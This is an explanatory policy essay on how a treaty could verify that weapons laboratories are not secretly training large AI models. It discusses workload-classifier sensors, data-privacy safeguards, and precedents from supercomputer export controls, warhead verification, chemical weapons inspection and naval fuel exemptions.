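| Readings | Use for detecting training | What they can still expose |
|---|---|---|
| Current in each chip's cable, 38,000 times a second | 95% of recordings classified correctly | Phases of the program, length of a time step |
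| Nine counters on each chip, once a second | 98% of windows classified correctly | Memory use, size and timing of jobs |
| Power of each node, every 30 seconds | Too slow to show a one-second training cycle | Size and timing of jobs |
| Energy used by the site, once a day | Can only limit the total amount of computing | Total use, and campaigns that last for days |

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was almost as accurate with slower sampling, so a monitor has no good reason to demand the fastest recordings. But slower recordings that are adequate for the monitor may also be enough for a spy. Copos and Peisert recognised programs from 120 readings a second, and Tang and colleagues recognised network designs from nine a second. None of these experiments found a rate at which a monitor could still detect training but a spy could no longer recognise programs.

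The monitor could also omit memory readings, the most revealing counter. This would make it much harder for a rival to estimate the number of cells in a simulation. However, Rahman and Tajdari added measures of how memory use changes over time to catch the disguises that are hardest to detect, so omitting the readings would weaken the classifier where a determined state is most likely to attack it.

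Adding random noise to the readings has a similar drawback. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the expert choices with random ones, they recovered less text, but still some. A spy can also reduce the noise by averaging. If the noise is independent, the error in an average of *n* readings shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √*n*, so averaging 10,000 readings reduces it a hundredfold. A campaign that runs for weeks provides plenty of readings to average.

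### Keeping the readings in the building

The monitor could instead collect detailed readings but analyse them inside the facility, where a sealed computer would run the classifier and release only the result. Warhead inspection specialists call this an information barrier. Baker and colleagues would also let inspectors examine the sensors' logs on site, under the operator's supervision, instead of sending the data abroad.

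If the device deletes its readings each day, the monitor loses little on the day of the measurement, because the classifier has the same data as before. But the monitor cannot check old readings for a disguise it discovers later. Such checks could reveal past violations, since the classifier in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments caught every disguise it had already learned.

The two sides could keep the recordings in a vault that neither can open alone. Chip counters would need little storage, about 16 gigabytes a day for 10,000 chips at two bytes per reading. Current probes at the slowest rate in the table would produce about 66 terabytes a day, or 24 petabytes a year. Getting a weapons laboratory to accept the vault would be harder than storing the data. The vault would hold years of records of the laboratory's activity in one place, and the laboratory would have to believe that no future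 agreement, theft or flaw in the lock would expose them.

### Devices that both sides distrust

The laboratory has to worry that the monitor's sensors contain a hidden transmitter or a way to sabotage the machine, while the monitor has to worry that the laboratory has altered them to report harmless work. Each would feel safest if it built the sensors and was the last to handle them, but they can't both do this.

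Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, public design and examine it together. The operator would watch the devices being made, scan them and take some apart. The monitor would rely on suppliers it trusts, use enclosures that reveal tampering and inspect a random sample.

Random sampling protects the monitor better than the operator. Suppose there are 10,000 sensors and each side dismantles 300 of them. If the monitor has hidden a transmitter in one sensor, the operator has a 3% chance of finding it. To hide a banned run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s over a year, the operator would have to falsify the sensors on 32 chips, and the monitor would have a 62% chance of finding at least one falsified sensor. The operator would therefore want to scan every device rather than a sample.

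The operator would also want to control what data leaves the building. Baker and colleagues propose disconnecting the devices from the internet and limiting the amount and content of the data they send. A hidden microphone is of little use if it can't send its recording anywhere. But an operator that controls the only outgoing channel can also withhold unfavorable results. The device could sign its results to prevent forgery, and the treaty could count a missing result as a failure, though an honest laboratory could then fail because of a broken cable.

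Joint inspection would also weaken detection by slowing updates to the classifier. The sensors can be simple, and so can the classifier, because a random forest is only a long list of comparisons. The computer that runs it is harder to examine, and both sides would have to approve every change to its software, including any retraining to catch new disguises. If each update took a year to negotiate, the classifier in use would always be out of date.

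### Delayed answers and fixed questions

In the Department of Energy review, launch dates are an example of information that effectively stops being secret once the event has happened. A laboratory might similarly accept the release of its computing schedule after a year, when a rival could no longer act on it. Problem size and methods do not lose their sensitivity this way, since the reviewers also wrote that there is "no such thing as an obsolete nuclear weapon design".

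Delay is a serious problem for a monitor who wants to prevent training. A large machine can complete a banned run in little more than a day, so with a 30-day delay the operator would have the finished model for four weeks before the monitor learned of it. It would make more sense to release the yes-or-no answer immediately and delay only the supporting records.

Fixed questions do more to limit what the monitor can learn. The treaty could specify one question, one threshold and one time of day, so that the monitor could not combine many answers to narrow down the size of a job. Baker and colleagues also point out that an operator that knows the tests in advance can work out what information should leave the building and look for anything extra. If the operator runs its own copy of the classifier on the same readings, it can predict each answer, and a mismatch would suggest a fault or a hidden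 function.

An operator with a copy of the classifier can use it to practise evading detection. In one attack that Rahman and Tajdari tested, the evader ran a copy in real time and switched to other work whenever the copy began to flag the current work as suspicious.

The monitor could keep the classifier secret to prevent this. The laboratory would then have to let unknown software analyse its most sensitive readings, and could not tell whether the software was built to detect AI training or a particular weapons code. Even a single yes-or-no result could reveal whether the laboratory was running that code.

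## Precedents for inspecting secret work without learning the secret

Long before anyone proposed limits on AI training, governments had to check things they couldn't fully see. American officials tried to keep other countries from using exported supercomputers to design weapons. Physicists built instruments to recognise a nuclear warhead without revealing its design, and chemical weapons inspectors visit plants whose owners have secrets to protect. But governments agreed that inspectors would not check submarine fuel at all.

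### A weather computer in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s, India wanted an American Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The same machine could have helped design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Inspectors had to rule out secret work on a machine declared for open work, the reverse of the problem at a weapons laboratory.

The United States at first wanted Americans to operate the supercomputer it planned to sell India and to make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the United States had reportedly dropped both demands by December 1986, but the terms were secret. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, the two governments settled in October 1987 on a Cray with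 one processor instead of the two-processor model India had asked for. The Indian weather centre, NCMRWF, dedicated the machine in March 1989. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct US security until 1994.

Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites an Indian newspaper report that the centre turned away scientists who wanted to run "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray's officials presented this as proof that the safeguards worked. It shows that the guards could stop people who asked openly, but not whether they would have noticed a missile calculation labelled as a weather forecast.

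The terms of the Indian deal are not public, but a later list of possible safeguards is. It appears in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, could choose from 36 conditions for each sale. These are the ones closest to the proposals for AI chips:

- The exporter's staff work at the computer centre and are present when the customer's security staff open accounts, assign passwords or sample data.
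- Security staff inspect the usage logs every day and keep them for at least a year.
- Users can develop programs freely within the approved purpose, but a program may use the machine's full resources only after staff have certified it. Users cannot change it afterwards without a new approval.
- Staff may stop a running job and examine its output.
- The operating system records how each certified program runs, so that staff can build a statistical profile of it.
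- An independent consultant, approved by both governments, audits the centre every three months at the customer's expense.

The statistical profile is an early version of workload classification. The exporter could also insist on doing all the maintenance, counting the spare parts and withholding the operating system's source code. The inspecting country could trust the equipment because one of its own companies had built and maintained it, an advantage that a Chinese monitor at Los Alamos would not have.

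These safeguards also did not protect the customer's secrets. Inspectors could read the programs, data and results, which is acceptable for a weather forecast but not for a weapons code.

### What the log readers and auditors found

The Next Platform, a trade publication, interviewed Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who tuned the company's supercomputers for weather forecasters in China. The export licence required an American citizen to check the logs, which recorded each program's name and running time. Every three months, Christidis sorted the jobs by user and application and wrote a report, which IBM passed to the US government. He pointed out that nobody would give a nuclear explosion program a revealing file name, so he had to go through everything. He never found anything suspicious.

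Christidis knew weather codes well enough to notice an odd one, and he worked beside the people who ran them. A monitor at a weapons laboratory would lack both advantages. However, his employer, IBM, sold the machines and would have lost business if he had reported a violation.

Most exported computers received much less attention. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government, reviewed the visits officials made after a sale. Its report *Export Controls* (1998) concludes that these visits could establish where a computer was but not what it was doing. Staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories told the auditors that a user could easily conceal how a computer was being used, and that the visiting officials had no computer training. A team of experts could have determined its use from the machine's internal data, but only at great cost and with deep access.

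The licence conditions were also enforced less strictly than they were written. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered all of this the exporter's responsibility.

A year later, GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reported how many visits officials had made. Congress had ordered the department to check every fast computer sold to about 50 countries of concern. In the first year, American companies exported 390 of these computers, and officials completed checks on 104, or 27%. In China they checked one out of 191, mainly because China had refused visits until June 1998 and afterwards allowed them only for sales with the right certificate. All 104 checks were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence. One unfinished check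 suggested that a distributor had sold two computers to a military customer.

The inspectors' guidelines included looking for security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. This clue is sensible at a bank but would be useless at a weapons laboratory, where all security is strict.

GAO's next report, *Export Controls* (December 2000), called the system "ineffective" in its title. Much of the trouble came from having a few officials try to check hundreds of mid-sized machines. Inspectors under a treaty on large AI runs could concentrate on a few dozen sites and give each one the attention that the Cray in New Delhi received. But neither more visits nor a more accurate address list would have shown the officials what a computer was doing.

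### The computer in the "black hole"

The closest case to a classified laboratory was in Israel. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes an application to export a Cray to a site that American staff could not enter. The US committee that reviewed nuclear-related exports opposed the sale because the machine "was going into a black hole". The government then raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer. The Cray fell below the new limit, so it no longer needed a security plan and could go to the closed site, although officials had not found a way to inspect secret work there.

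The United States ended up with less influence over India's supercomputers. India agreed to buy a second Cray, for a research institute in Bangalore, but American officials argued about its safeguards for two years and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India was linking ordinary processors into its own supercomputer, Param. Auerbach reports that the newest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had tried to buy, and India could use it for nuclear work without anyone's permission. American experts never confirmed its speed because India did not let them test it. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the sale, still considered the outcome a success because the United States had not supplied the better machine.

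Safeguards on exports work only while the buyer can't get the same goods from another supplier. This is why the White House agreed in 1991 to consult Japan before either country sold a supercomputer to a state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) record. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a state could build chips outside the treaty.

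The old rules were reduced, but in August 2026 the Export Administration Regulations still required a security plan for some computer exports. An earlier standard plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, requires the customer to keep two years of logs and accept short-notice inspections of any program on the machine.

### Red and green lights for plutonium

Warhead inspectors cannot ask for that kind of access, because the warhead itself is secret. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative so that the agency could confirm that containers held plutonium from weapons without learning the shape or exact composition of the parts inside.

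The three parties chose a few attributes that such a part should have. Detectors outside the container would measure its gamma rays and neutrons. A computer behind an information barrier would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1) and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The inspector would see only a green or red light for each attribute, while the measurements stayed behind the barrier.

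As with sensors in a computing centre, neither side could simply trust a device the other had built. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the initiative ended in 2002 before the agency used the method to inspect any weapons plutonium.

Britain and Norway began working on the problem of trust in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain was not allowed to teach it how to make them, so the partners had a real secret to protect. They designed a simple gamma-ray detector together so that neither had to accept the other's equipment. They planned to build identical copies and let the inspectors choose some at random to take apart, while the warhead's owner controlled the copy used near the warhead. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and Britain playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

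The exercise showed that the two sides could agree on a device and on rules for handling it. Attribute checks still had a basic weakness, because any sufficiently large piece of weapons-grade plutonium passes them. A state could present a crude lump and keep the warhead.

### Comparing two warheads without recording either

A comparison with a genuine warhead would catch the crude lump. This would normally require storing a detailed measurement of the genuine warhead, which would be one of the most sensitive files in the country. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to compare two objects without creating that record.

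The inspector sends a beam of neutrons through the object onto a set of detectors. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the counts form a crude image of the inside. But before the inspection, the owner puts counts into the detectors. The detectors contain a gel in which each neutron leaves a bubble, so they need no electronics and can hold those earlier counts as bubbles.

Here is a small example with invented numbers and three detectors:

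1. The two sides agree that a genuine warhead should give a total of 1,000 bubbles in each detector.
2. The owner knows that a genuine warhead lets through 200, 650 and 400 neutrons at the three positions. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with the difference: 800, 350 and 600.
3. The owner prepares two such sets of detectors. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under inspection.
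4. The inspector exposes both objects to the same number of neutrons and counts the bubbles.

| Detector | Preloaded bubbles | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by an altered object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead produces a total of 1,000 at every detector. The inspector knew that number in advance, so he or she learns nothing about the design from the result. If someone has removed some metal in front of the first detector, that detector's total rises to 1,100. Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of the total, which is 32 here, so an increase of 100 is more than three times the usual variation. A longer exposure would make smaller changes detectable.

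The owner could cheat by preloading 700 instead of 800 in the first detector, to suit the altered object. But the inspector might put that set behind the reference warhead, and the first detector would then read 900. With one honest set and one false set, the owner has a 50% chance of escaping detection. Each repeat of the test with new detectors halves that chance, to about 3% after five rounds.

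The random variation could itself reveal the secret. If the owner preloaded exactly 800 bubbles every time, only the number of new bubbles would vary, and with about 200 of them the total would vary by about 14. An inspector who saw totals varying by 14 instead of 32 could work out how many neutrons had come through. The owner therefore lets the preload vary in the same random way as a neutron count, so that the total varies by about 32 however many of the bubbles were preloaded.

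The protection holds only when the objects match. If a genuine warhead is slightly out of position, the totals are uneven and reveal something about its shape.

In 2016, Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico built a working version of a neutron test meant to compare warheads without revealing their design. They used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads, and their detectors could tell when the patterns differed. Fast neutrons don't distinguish isotopes very well, so a state might substitute a similar metal. In 2018, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested a method that uses high-energy photons and responds to particular isotopes, also on stand-ins for warheads. No arms treaty has adopted either method.

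Both methods also need a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine. One suggestion is to pick it at random from a deployed missile, on the assumption that no state would arm its missiles with fakes.

### Covered equipment and restricted chemistry

Chemical weapons inspectors have more practical experience. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited weapons depots and ordinary chemical factories since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Any member state can also request a challenge inspection at a site it suspects, including a military one.

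The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lets the inspected state protect secrets through managed access. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, limit some rooms to a single inspector or let the inspectors pick a certain share of the buildings at random. The annex treats computers as something to hide, and the state may cover them and log them off.

In return, a state that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. A state that covers a machine, for example, might show inspectors the pipes leading to it or let them take a sample from the waste. This puts the burden on the side that wants secrecy. Under the draft treaty, however, a computing laboratory would have no agreed list of alternatives to offer.

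Samples could reveal a company's products, so the inspected state may limit the analysis to whether chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention are present. The inspectors' instrument separates a sample into its components, breaks up the molecules of each and weighs the fragments. Software then compares the resulting pattern with a library. In restricted mode, the library contains only chemicals relevant to the convention and the inspectors see only the matches, so a secret but legal ingredient never appears on the screen.

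The inspectors bring their own instruments, which the inspected state may examine on arrival. Both sides know which substances the software searches for, and a chemical produces the same fragments in every country. This makes the result much easier to trust than a secret classifier's.

Inspectors who use a restricted library can identify only the chemicals in it. The nerve agents known as Novichoks were missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists until 2020, two years after someone used one in the English city of Salisbury. A classifier that covers only published ways to train a neural network would likewise miss unpublished ones.

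The convention's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, a better outcome than any warhead measurement has achieved. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access at a suspected military site has been rehearsed many times but never tested in a real challenge inspection.

### Submarine fuel that nobody inspects

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to build nuclear weapons but allows them to operate nuclear-powered submarines. The reactor designs are secret, and the fuel may be bomb-grade uranium. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection while the material is in a military use that the treaty permits.

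The state must tell the agency that it is moving the material to military use, promise not to use it in weapons, and report its total amount and composition. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agreement expressly bars the arrangement from requiring classified knowledge of the military activity. The agency therefore knows what material enters the activity and what should return, but relies on the state's word about what happens to it in between.

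No state used the exemption for half a century. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan. In 2021, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the AUKUS partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Australia asked the IAEA to negotiate the necessary arrangement in 2023, and the partners plan to deliver the first submarines in the early 2030s.

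Critics worry about the amount of uranium and the example the arrangement sets for other states. Outside estimates put several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium in each submarine, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form as enough for a bomb. The partners answer that the reactors will arrive as sealed units that never need refuelling, and that Australia will not build plants to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. To make a weapon, Australia would have to take a submarine out of service, cut open the reactor and process the fuel in a plant it doesn't have. The IAEA could watch for such a plant without seeing the reactor.

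A similar exemption for a weapons laboratory's computer would be simple to write, but the computer could do banned training without a second plant. El Capitan could complete a run at the draft treaty's ban threshold in 30 hours, so a year's exemption would allow time for about 290 such runs. Fuel can also be measured after a voyage, whereas used chip time leaves nothing to measure, and the finished model fits on a few storage drives.

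An exemption makes more sense for small or slow machines, and the draft treaty already leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s alone.

### What transfers to a computing centre

Each method depended on something that a weapons laboratory's computer does not provide:

| Precedent | What the inspectors rely on | What a computing monitor lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exported supercomputers | Access to programs, logs and results | Permission to read them |
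| Warhead attributes | Radiation that plutonium always emits | A sign of training that software cannot change |
| Warhead comparison | A genuine reference warhead | A reference program known to be permitted |
| Restricted chemical analysis | A complete enough list of banned substances | A list that covers disguised and future training methods |
| Submarine fuel | Material that still exists afterwards | Anything left over from used chip time |

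The lack of a reference is the hardest problem to solve. A warhead design stays the same for decades, and all warheads of one type should be nearly identical. The inspector can also take a reference warhead from a missile, where its position is evidence that it is genuine. Where a secret program runs on a supercomputer doesn't show that it is a weapons simulation, so the monitor could not rule out the contaminated reference that Kimpson warned about.

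Programs also change far more often than warheads. Suppose a laboratory used the preloading trick on power recordings, so that a run of the declared code gave a flat line. Each new version of the code would need a new reference. Even the same code with a different input might give an uneven line, and the bumps would reveal how the two runs differed. Kimpson's detector already had this problem with correctly declared AI work when its reference was too short. Uneven results should be rare for warheads but could be routine for programs, and each one would reveal a little about the secret work.

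Attributes transfer no better, because programmers choose how training uses a chip, whereas physics fixes the radiation of plutonium. A weapons laboratory also has to prove that AI training is absent, while the owner in the Trilateral Initiative wanted to prove that plutonium was present. Arms inspectors have checked for absence too. Under the New START treaty of 2010, they could measure the neutrons from a covered object to confirm that it was not a warhead. The test revealed little, since a harmless object has no secret radiation. At a laboratory, the counterpart of the harmless object is the weapons simulation, so the measurement itself is sensitive.

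The rules for handling equipment transfer to data centres better than the measurements do. Baker and colleagues already propose joint examination and random sampling for sensors in a data centre. Parts of managed access would work there too. A laboratory could clear secret data from a few racks that inspectors chose at random, then let them confirm the number and type of chips. It could also be required to provide an agreed alternative whenever it refused a request. These steps would verify the hardware but not what it had computed.

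### How much certainty to demand

No precedent offered complete certainty, and the parties still had to decide whether to sign. Daley illustrates this with the 1963 argument over three or seven inspections a year. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 70 tremors a year had looked suspicious and that inspectors had picked among them at random. Seven inspections would have had a 10% chance of catching a single hidden test, and three would have had a 4% chance. If a state had hidden five tests, the chance of catching at least one would have been 42% with seven inspections and 20% with three. A weapons programme usually needs a series of tests, so even weak inspections pose a serious risk to it. With AI, one completed training run may be enough, which would give the monitor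 only one chance to catch it.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon argue that verification should tolerate some imperfection. They consider politics, not technology, the main obstacle to nuclear verification throughout its history, and they warn against designing a system around the worst case. They describe the IAEA's aim as detecting the diversion of significant quantities of material in good time. The agency does not try to find every missing gram.

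A treaty on AI would need its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) "significant quantity", set as an amount of computation that inspectors must be able to detect. None of the methods tested so far can account for a classified machine's time precisely enough to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, but even a fairly crude system would detect one of 10^26 FLOP. The IAEA's standard for timely detection is harder to apply to AI. The agency aims to detect a diversion of unused bomb-grade material within about a month, whereas a banned AI run on a large machine can finish in little more than a day.

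Daley is less sure that tolerance will last. Better analysis software helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them extract secrets from the same data, so the operator will want to share less. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then cite the remaining doubt to demand more access. Daley also notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting a rough balance. A state that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept a balance or an uncertain inspection.

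His own test case is less restrictive than a ban. The United States and China could continue to train models, but would declare every training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. This would give each country warning of the other's progress, so neither had to fear a sudden leap. A laboratory could then admit to training a large surrogate model without breaking a limit, which removes one reason to hide it. The monitor would still have to find undeclared runs using the same instruments, and the same secrets would restrict what it could inspect.

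Missing a larger run matters more. A run just above 10^24 FLOP is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, so missing it would probably not change the balance between two leading states, unless training methods had become far more efficient. A small chance of missing a run a hundred times larger would be harder to tolerate, but a monitor is also less likely to miss a run of that size.
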